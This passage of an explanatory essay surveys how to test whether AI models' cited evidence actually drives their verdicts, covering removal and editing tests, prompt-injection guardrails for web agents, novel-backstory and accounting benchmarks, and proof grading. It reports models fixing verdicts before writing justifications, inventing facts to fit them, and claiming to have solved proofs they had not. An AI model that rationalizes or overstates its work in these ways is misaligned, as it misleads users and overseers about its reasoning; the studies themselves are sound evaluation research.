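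DATUM's advantage depends on having data from which a program can recompute each claim. This would be possible for few of the physics arguments and not for plot holes. Where a program can recompute the claims, the results can help to repair a solution. Wang gave GPT-4o its own wrong solutions with a checker's feedback, and it corrected 103 of 124 using DATUM's reports and 83 using the sentence-by-sentence judge's. DATUM's reports also contain the recomputed result and a suggested fix, so locating the error more accurately is probably only part of the reason for the difference.

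## Whether the cited passage is what the verdict rests on

A model can cite the right passage without basing its verdict on it. Suppose a model answers "yes" about the lighthouse story only because questions about errors usually come with a text that contains one. It then looks for something to cite and picks sentences 4 and 7. The citation gets full marks, but the model would have answered "yes" even if the story had no contradiction. The swapped-answer experiment on physics solutions produced this kind of failure. Some checkers believed a right answer was wrong, and they went on to name errors in sound steps.

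Models often seem to settle on an answer before they write out their reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, recorded the internal activity of five small models just before they began to reason in writing, and used it to predict their final answers. The predictions had an AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) of at least 0.98 on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, the task on which written reasoning helped the models most. Finding two sentences that conflict may be closer to logical deduction, but the study did not test that task.

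When Cox and colleagues pushed models' internal activity towards the opposite answer, the models sometimes invented facts to support that answer. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rationalizing when a model's decision about whether to use a tool was changed.

A verdict reached before the evidence is cited can still depend on that evidence. A person may notice at once that a woman who cannot swim is swimming, and only afterwards point to the two sentences that contradict each other. To find out whether a model's verdict depends on the sentences it cites, one has to change them and ask again.

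### Plausible and faithful evidence

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. For a cited passage, the practical question about faithfulness is whether the verdict depends on it.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) is about systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It gives the example of a model that already knows the capital of Germany, answers from memory, and then cites a document that agrees. The citation is correct even though the answer doesn't depend on the document.

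Scoring evidence against an answer key measures something close to plausibility, because the key records what people accept as evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people don't know how the model decides, and if they did, they would not need an explanation. They recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation leaves something out.

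### Removing, isolating and editing the evidence

The usual formulas come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Let *x* be the full text, *r* the cited passages and *m* the probability that the model gives to its original verdict. Then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

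sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

Comprehensiveness is high if the model loses confidence when the passages are removed. Sufficiency is close to zero if the model is about as confident with only the passages as with the full text, so a low score is better.

Applied to a model that answers "yes" to the lighthouse story and cites sentences 4 and 7, the tests go as follows:

1. Remove sentences 4 and 7. The "yes" should become "no".
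2. Keep only sentences 4 and 7. The "yes" should stand.
3. Edit the story so that the conflict disappears, for example by changing sentence 4 to "Marsh had learned to swim as a girl". The "yes" should become "no".

The table shows invented results for three models that all cite sentences 4 and 7. In the last row, sentence 4 is back to its original wording, and in sentence 7 Marsh pulls the dinghy in with a boathook instead of swimming out to it.

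| Probability of "yes" for | Model that compares 4 with 7 | Model that flags nearly everything | Model that reacts to "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full story | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Story without 4 and 7 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Only 4 and 7 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Sentence 4 edited | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Sentence 7 edited | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The model that flags nearly everything has a sufficiency of 0.05, which looks excellent, but its comprehensiveness is only 0.02. Isolation is therefore weak evidence unless the same model answers "no" to other pairs of sentences. The model that reacts to "never" is harder to detect. It matches the first model on removal, isolation and the edit to sentence 4, because each of these tests keeps or removes "never" and the contradiction together. Only the edit to sentence 7 distinguishes the two models, because it resolves the contradiction but leaves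 "never" in place. A thorough test therefore edits each side of the contradiction in turn.

One explanation can be more plausible than another but less faithful. DeYoung and colleagues compared ways of scoring which words mattered to a model that classified film reviews. Attention weights, which control how much each word contributes inside the network, agreed better with people's markings than LIME, a method that estimates importance by varying the input (0.417 against 0.280, with 0.259 for random scores). But removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more than removing those with the highest attention weights (0.187 against 0.129).

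The two qualities can also improve together. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model when removing the text it cited made its response less likely and when keeping only that text preserved the response. This raised its citation F1 on a standard benchmark by up to 5.3 points.

### Removal also damages the text

Without sentence 7, the lighthouse story reads "She finished her flour and lived on fish. She rowed it to the mainland." A model could reasonably call that an error. It would then answer "yes" again in the removal test, even if its first "yes" had depended entirely on the contradiction.

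Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual texts were to a small instruction-tuned model, Gemma 2B, after important words were deleted or replaced. They called a text unusual if it was less predictable to the model than 99% of the original sentences. Deleting the words made 20% to 81% of texts unusual, depending on how the researchers chose the words, and replacing them with a placeholder made at least 93% unusual. When another model rewrote the words fluently, the share was between 1% and 11%. Deleting whole sentences probably does less damage than deleting words within them, but these results are a good reason to prefer editing to deletion.

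Surprise was much less of a problem for a version of Gemma trained on the task itself, where no method made more than 2.3% of texts unusual. Most models in error-detection tests are general-purpose, so the higher figures are more relevant.

*ICE* (2026) uses more than one kind of intervention, since each distorts the text in its own way. Another precaution is to remove the same number of uncited sentences and see whether the verdict changes as often as when the cited ones are removed.

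If the text contains a second contradiction, the verdict can also stay "yes" after the cited passage is removed. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) lists this kind of redundancy as a known difficulty because it makes a faithful explanation look unfaithful. An unchanged "yes" therefore has at least three possible explanations: other evidence, damage to the text, or a verdict that never depended on the passage.

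### Two good locators, 41 points apart

*Beyond the Verdict* (Lee and Choi, 2026) applies the editing test to guardrails, models that check web pages for an AI agent. The guardrail receives a user's instruction and a screenshot, and decides whether any text on the page would divert the agent from the instruction. If so, it quotes the text and draws a box around it. The benchmark has 9,954 instruction-screenshot pairs, and the exact position of the offending text is known.

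Lee and Choi then changed one side of the conflict at a time, using only cases that the guardrail had correctly flagged. In one test, they wrote a new instruction that asked for exactly what the quoted text said. In the other, they kept the instruction and replaced the quoted text with text that agreed with the instruction, in the same place and style. Either change removes the conflict, so the guardrail should clear the case.

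| Model | Right place, when correctly flagged | Cleared after new instruction | Cleared after new page text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 94.0% | 58.7% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 88.6% | 99.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.8% | 55.2% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 47.6% | 89.8% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 11.7% | 29.9% | 65.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.8% | 52.9% | 22.9% |

Qwen3-VL-32B and GPT-5.6-luna were the best at marking the right place, but they differed by 41 points when the instruction changed. Qwen3-VL-32B still flagged text that the user had now asked the agent to follow in about 40% of cases. The clinical-note models that quoted the error sentence but also flagged the matching note without the error had a similar weakness.

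The size of the gap between the two models depends on the test. In one test, the instruction changed and the guardrail judged only its own quotation, without seeing the page again. This tests whether it can relate the quotation to an instruction, which is only indirect evidence about how it reached the first verdict. In another, the text on the page changed and the guardrail repeated the whole task, and the gap was about 10 points.

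The wording of the question also mattered. When Lee and Choi asked simply whether following the quoted text would depart from the instruction, Llama-4-Scout's score on the first test rose from 29.9% to 91.2%, and Qwen3-VL-32B's rose to 73.1%. So some of the failures came from how the models approached the task, not from an inability to compare the two texts.

Marking the right place made almost no difference on the page-text test. Qwen3-VL-32B cleared 69.7% of the cases in which it had marked the right place, compared with 69.5% of all the cases it had correctly flagged. For GPT-5.6-luna, the figures were 79.7% and 79.8%.

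The published rates also imply that Qwen3-VL-32B flagged the harmless version about 30% of the time when it had flagged the original, but only about 10% when it had not. Some of its verdicts probably depended on things the two versions share, such as the rest of the page or the look of the added text.

A model can find the right evidence but draw its box in the wrong place. When Llama-4-Scout correctly flagged a page, it quoted the right text 91% of the time but put its box in the right place only 12% of the time.

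### Verdicts with many grounds

A contradiction usually rests on two or three sentences, but other verdicts draw on many facts at once. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked eight Claude, GPT and Gemini configurations to choose a financial advisor for each of 100 invented clients and to name the three facts about the client that had most influenced the choice. The researchers then changed each of the client's 18 facts in turn and counted how often the choice changed.

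In 57.6% of responses, at least one uncited fact had more influence than the weakest cited one. This test is strict because it compares the most influential of 15 uncited facts with the least influential of three cited ones. Each score comes from only three trials, so some uncited facts would score higher by chance. But the order in which the models listed their three facts also agreed only modestly with the measured influence, with an average rank correlation of 0.35.

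More reasoning seemed to help GPT-5.4 choose which facts to cite. On the isolation test, which kept one fact and hid the other 17, the share of responses that left out a stronger fact fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting. The order of the cited facts did not improve steadily.

### A verdict fixed before its justification

Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, studied LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model whose verdict can be observed as it forms. The model starts from blanks and can fill in the words of its answer in any order. It had to decide whether each of 500 real-world claims was true or false, using evidence supplied with the claim, and write a short justification.

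LLaDA-8B settled on its verdict within the first few steps, even when prompted to give the justification first. Its accuracy fell from 86.2% when it could decide at any time to 71.9% when it had to write 90% of the justification first. It often had the right verdict early but dropped it as errors built up in the justification.

Devasier then inserted a wrong verdict and let the model write the justification. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the inserted verdict and supported the right one. In the other 56%, it supported the wrong verdict, mostly through faulty logic (37%) or invented facts (13%). Another language model sorted the justifications into these groups, so the percentages depend on its judgement.

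The last test did the reverse, giving the model the corrupted justifications and asking only for a verdict. The model was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when it received justifications written by people. The 57.3% figure doesn't show how strongly the corrupted justifications biased the model toward answering "false", which it did for 83% of the true claims and 73% of the false ones.

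These results are compatible, although they seem to conflict. In an ordinary run, the verdict came before the finished justification, so it could not have depended on it. When a justification was already in place, the verdict conformed to it. Showing that a model *can* base a verdict on a piece of text therefore does not show that it did so in an ordinary run. The study covers a single 8-billion-parameter model of an unusual type, and Devasier notes that the pattern may not hold for problems that need several steps of deduction.

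### Looking at the right place and still answering wrongly

Conversely, the right passage can influence a model's processing, but not enough to produce the right answer. In *Magnifying What Matters*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned pages of text into images and had four vision-language models answer questions about them. They measured each model's attention to every patch of the image. In the middle and later layers, attention rose sharply on the patches that contained the evidence, almost as strongly when the final answer was wrong as when it was right.

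To see whether the models could make better use of that evidence, the researchers printed it at 1.5 times the normal size and asked Qwen3-VL-8B the same 1,000 questions again.

| | Right with enlarged evidence | Wrong with enlarged evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right with normal page | 26.0% | 5.5% |
| Wrong with normal page | 21.9% | 46.6% |

When the relevant passage was enlarged, accuracy rose from 31.5% to 47.9%, and about a third of the wrong answers became right. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models had located the evidence but failed to use it. But the enlargement made the letters easier to read and also showed the model which passage mattered, which the researchers knew from the answer key. The experiment cannot separate these effects. It does show that attention to the right passage is weak evidence that the answer rests on it.

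### If the reader can check the passage

How the model came to cite a passage doesn't matter when the passage settles the question by itself and the reader is able to judge it. Sentences 4 and 7 contradict each other however the model found them, and an editor who reads them can correct the story. Similarly, a wrong total in a table or a false step in a proof is still an error even if the model found it by luck.

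Checkable evidence can help even when another model does the checking. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) trained a small model to decide which answers to questions about images a user should accept. The small model judged whether the parts of the image that the answering model had zoomed in on were relevant and supported the answer. On one benchmark, it could accept an average of 70.8% of the answers from OpenAI's o3 at error limits between 1% and 30%, compared with 61.0% for a similar checker trained only to predict whether an answer was right. The small model needed no access to o3's internal workings.

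An explanation can be useful without being faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, but the highlights would not help them understand how the system decides.

The reply fails when the cited passage does not settle the question. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with the reasons for it. The judge can check whether the reasons are true and relevant, but even if they are, the judge cannot tell whether the prediction should count if it depended on something else. The same problem arises with advisor recommendations and risk scores, because no two sentences can prove them right.

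It also fails when the user wants to know what the model will do with the next document. The editor who has confirmed one contradiction knows that this story needs correcting, but doesn't know whether the model would also have flagged a sound story. Someone who relies on the model's "no", or lets a guardrail act without supervision, needs to know what the verdicts depend on.

Finally, the reader's check can go wrong. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave Qwen2.5-7B five passages per question and had it cite one after each sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from one sentence of the answer to the end of a passage that sentence had not cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer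 but cited a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which now ended with "Heath Ledger plays the".

The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of sentences on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three models that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B to search for correct answers did no better. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading, since the altered passage does contain the words of the claim and the model was prompted to answer from the passages. But a hurried reader checking the citation in the cartoon summary would find those words and might look no further.

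## What each score allows one to claim about reasoning

When a paper reports that a model got 80% of the verdicts right on a test of contradictions in stories, readers may conclude that the model can reason about stories. That conclusion needs several premises:

1. The model gave the right verdict on 80% of the test stories.
2. It did so because it found the contradictions, or checked the story and found none.
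3. Finding them took reasoning about the plot and not, for example, a memory of the published story.
4. The test stories are typical of the stories that the conclusion is about.

A yes/no test measures only the 80%. Asking for evidence helps show whether the model found the contradictions, at least when it answers "yes", but it can't show that the stories were new to the model or that they are typical.

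| High score | Claim it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | The model can tell these flawed texts from these clean ones | A surface cue or memory |
| Both-correct rate | Its verdict responds to the edit | A cue in the edited words |
| Overall hit rate | It can point to the place of the error | The passage stands out for another reason |
| Correct explanation | It can say why the passages conflict | It had already chosen the verdict and then looked for a reason |
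| "Yes" becomes "no" when either side of the conflict is edited | Its verdict depends on the conflict | Some other difference between the versions |

### Does the test measure what its name says?

Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures something they cannot observe directly, such as a personality trait. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. For each benchmark, a team of 29 experts recorded the phenomenon it was meant to measure, the task, the metric and the claims its makers based on the results.

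Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure. Exact matching, which compares the answer with the key without checking how the model reached it, was the only metric in 40.7% of the benchmarks and one of several in another 40.6%. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52) on the 46 papers reviewed twice.

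Bean and colleagues use the example of GSM8K, which scores the final answers to grade-school word problems. They consider the score generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a measure of "logical reasoning". ProcessBench supports this distinction, since solutions with right answers rarely contained a false step on GSM8K but often did on Olympiad problems.

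### Invented backstories for characters in novels

The gap between right answers and right reasons varies from task to task. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) measured it for long novels. In its test, a model must judge whether an invented backstory for a character is consistent with the book. In one backstory, Eustace Scrubb from the Narnia books is born in London, but according to the answer key, the novel has him born in Cambridge. Most items are harder, and 88% require evidence from more than one part of the book.

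For the human comparison, three people who had not worked on the answer key judged 100 items from books they knew. They gave the right verdict on 82% and had valid reasons for it on 79%. Yu and colleagues read the models' reasons by hand, which was so laborious that they checked only the best run of selected systems.

| | Right verdict | Right verdict with valid reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 82% | 79% |
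| OpenAI Deep Research, with web search | 63% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1, from memory | 65% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with excerpts | 66% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with excerpts | 66% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B, with excerpts | 64% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 69% | 43% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed the humans by 13 points on verdicts and by 36 on reasons. At least 37% of its correct verdicts had flawed reasons, compared with about 4% of the humans'. All the other systems except Deep Research also trailed the humans by more than 30 points on reasons. With 100 items, each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between humans and models, but it could change the ranking of the models on reasons.

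One of the backstories concerns Taishi Ci, a warrior in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. He rescues an officer named Wu Anguo, who thanks him with a treatise on military strategy. The answer key lists this as a contradiction because the novel portrays both men as fighters and never as strategists. A model also answered "contradict", but its reason was that Wu Anguo had no connection with Beihai, where the backstory has him serving. That reason is false, because in the novel he fights for Beihai's forces.

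The study shows that these 2025 models gave correct verdicts more often than they had good grounds for them. It is weaker evidence that the models reasoned worse than people, because the people knew the books, while the models worked from memory, web searches or at most forty short excerpts.

### The right fault with the wrong records

*FinRCA-Bench* (Ghawate, 2026) found an even larger gap in tests on company accounts. The benchmark consists of artificial invoices, payments, ledger entries and bank transactions with 15 kinds of planted fault, such as an invoice paid twice. A system must name the fault, or say there is none, and return the records that show it.

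In the main experiment, a search program gave GPT-5.6 Sol about 20 records per case. The model named the right class in 318 of 439 cases (72.4%). In 311 of the 437 cases with scored evidence, the class was right but the returned records were wrong or incomplete. Only 7 right answers came with all the evidence the key required.

Luck is unlikely to explain most of the 311, since there were sixteen classes to choose from. Ghawate suggests that the records may contain redundant clues, that the key may require more than a diagnosis needs, or that the model may use shortcuts. In the published counts, the model was right in 64 of 79 cases (81%) when the search program had supplied sufficient evidence, and in 254 of 349 (73%) when it had not. Missing records therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that many of them were unnecessary for the diagnosis, although the two groups of cases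 may also differ in difficulty.

### Final answers and full proofs

In mathematics, experts have graded whole arguments as well as answers. By early 2025, leading models matched top human competitors in contests that ask only for a number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42 (30%), and seven scored below 5%. The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem.

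The olympiad is also harder than the number contests, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of grading. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) separated them by having experts grade full solutions to problems normally graded only on the final answer. When the proof also had to be correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. Two models with the same final-answer score can therefore differ widely in how often their proofs are correct.

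These 2025 results no longer describe what the best systems can do. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, both in ordinary mathematical prose and in formal languages that a computer can check.

Grading proofs written in prose is still difficult. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 olympiad solutions and had two experts grade each from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. None of the 20 language models tested matched this level of agreement.

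Automatic graders can still be good at comparing models. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average grades for 14 models correlated at 0.93 or higher with the experts' averages, but the paper recommends that people also check the grades of individual proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) suggests why: its grader was more than a point too generous on 10.8% of solutions and more than a point too harsh on 12.2%. Such errors largely cancel out in an average, but not in the grade of a single proof.

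### A proof that a machine can check

Graders don't need to judge each step of a formal proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and a small program called a kernel checks them.

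On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Asking a model whether the hypothesis was true would not have shown whether it could find a proof, because any model could have output the correct answer, "yes", without one.

The proof has 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct after checking four things:

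1. *The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.* It was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and experts had vetted it.
2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. *The code proves that statement and not a similar one.* Two independent tools compared them.
4. *Every step is valid.* Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

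*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also reports that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checkers can have bugs, and AI agents are good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes how Lean's developers responded to such discoveries by adding more kernels. One comes with a proof that it is consistent if set theory is. Using several kernels makes it unlikely that the same bug affects them all.

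Only the first check depends on human judgement about meaning, and it can fail. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the blog post that set out the four criteria, gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also covers 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all, though OpenAI never said that it did.

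The Riemann proof is complete evidence that the theorem is true, whether or not the written steps reflect how Claude found them. The proof doesn't show how much of the reasoning was Claude's and how much was Alpöge's, or how often Claude would succeed on other problems. People can also verify a proof this way without understanding it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) offers a 265-page draft explanation, which still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

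### Why a story or a contract has no such check

A computer could easily confirm that these three statements are inconsistent: Marsh never learned to swim, everyone who swims has learned to swim, and Marsh swam to the dinghy. But the lighthouse story contains only the first and third. Somebody has to supply the second, decide that it holds in this story (it might not in a fairy tale), and translate the English into logic. Experts can check a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis once for everybody, but each new story would need its own translation.

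A later sentence can also remove a contradiction, for example by revealing that Marsh had lied about being unable to swim. A formal proof, by contrast, stays valid however many statements one adds. To deal with this problem when labelling backstories, Yu and colleagues told annotators to treat what characters say as true unless the book exposes it as a lie, and to assume that nothing happened between the backstory and the novel. Without such rules, a reader could explain away almost any conflict.

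Contracts are similar. Two clauses that seem to conflict may be compatible because of a definition on another page, and the meaning of a word such as "reasonable" may depend on what a court later decides. A computer can check the parts that reduce to arithmetic, as DATUM did with distances on a map, but it can't check how the rest is interpreted.

### When a plain verdict is enough

Yes/no verdicts are easy to score objectively. The answer key needs only one label per text, and nobody has to decide whether a quotation is close enough. If a model gets nearly everything right on a hidden test with equal numbers of flawed and clean texts, luck can't explain its score.

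The guessing model from the first section shows how strong this argument is. Let *S* be sensitivity and *T* specificity, and suppose that a model which finds nothing says "yes" equally often to flawed and clean texts. The share of its correct "yes" answers that are lucky guesses is then

(1 − *S*)(1 − *T*) / (*S* × *T*)

With *S* = 0.65 and *T* = 0.50, this gives 54%, or 35 of the 65 correct answers in the original example. For a given accuracy *a* above one half, the share is largest when *S* and *T* both equal *a*, so it can't exceed ((1 − *a*)/*a*)².

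| Accuracy on a balanced test | Largest possible share of lucky guesses among correct "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| 57.5% | 55% |
| 65% | 29% |
| 80% | 6% |
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.01% |

For scores above about 90%, asking for evidence to rule out luck is hardly worth the trouble. But the formula doesn't cover cues or memory. If the planted sentences had a telltale style in 95% of flawed texts and in no clean ones, a model could reach 97.5% accuracy without finding a single contradiction. Yu and colleagues report a real example of the effect of memory, in which GPT-4o correctly judged 80.2% of the claims in the public part of NoCha, the test about whole novels, without being given the books, and luck explains little of that score.

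High accuracy on a balanced test can also mislead when one of the two classes is rare in practice. If a model has 99% sensitivity and specificity but only one text in a hundred is flawed, half of the texts it flags have no flaw. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a more extreme case. GPT-5 judged 48 flawed proofs of two hard olympiad problems and accepted 7, so its accuracy was 85% even though every proof it accepted was wrong.

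Evidence scores, for their part, add the graders' mistakes. Two judges in the study by Dekoninck and colleagues agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both graded. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904, so *p* ≈ 0.05

Even a model whose proofs were all correct would then seem to fail 5% of the time. Suppose that judges reject a share *r* of the solutions with right answers, and that they err equally often on good and bad proofs. The true share of bad proofs is

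(*r* − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*)

This gives about 3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8%, and more than a quarter for o3's loss of almost 30%. On these problems, checking only final answers would have been a good measure for Gemini and much less work, but it would not have been a good measure for o3. Finding this difference between the models required grading some proofs.

Verdicts are also enough when a user only wants texts sorted. In FinRCA-Bench, a conventional classifier got 95.4% of the classes right, far more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but returned no evidence. It used features that Ghawate had designed around the kinds of planted fault, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar set of accounts.

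### What a low score shows

One can conclude that a model *cannot* reason about something only by assuming that it had the information it needed and that the scoring would have recognized a good answer, and either assumption can be false.

The records GPT-5.6 Sol returned met FinRCA-Bench's strictest evidence rule in 5.7% of cases. But the search program had supplied every record that rule requires in only 80 of 437 cases, so the model could have scored at most 18.3%. The answer key also lists about six records per case, so a model that returned only the two that establish the answer would fail the rule. Ghawate cautions that no person judged whether the cited records supported the model's explanations.

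Insufficient evidence can also lead to wrong classifications. Excluding technical failures, the model was wrong in 110 cases, and in 95 of them it had not received enough evidence. It missed all 28 cases in which a bank transaction had no counterpart in the company's books. The decisive evidence in these cases is the absence of a record, which a search that follows links between existing records can't return.

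Strict matching can make a model look worse than it is, as it did for GPT-5 on FIND. A wrong final answer can also hide mostly sound reasoning. On one olympiad problem, the model QwQ correctly found that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but gave only "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues think it had learned in training to give a single boxed answer.

Scoring people under the same rules helps to show whether the test is at fault. In the study by Ospanov and colleagues, a second expert gave the same mark as the first only 58% of the time, so a grader that matches an expert half the time is not far below human agreement. In PRELUDE, by contrast, people had valid reasons for 79% of their verdicts, so the grading alone is unlikely to explain why the models had them for only 43–51%. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with people.
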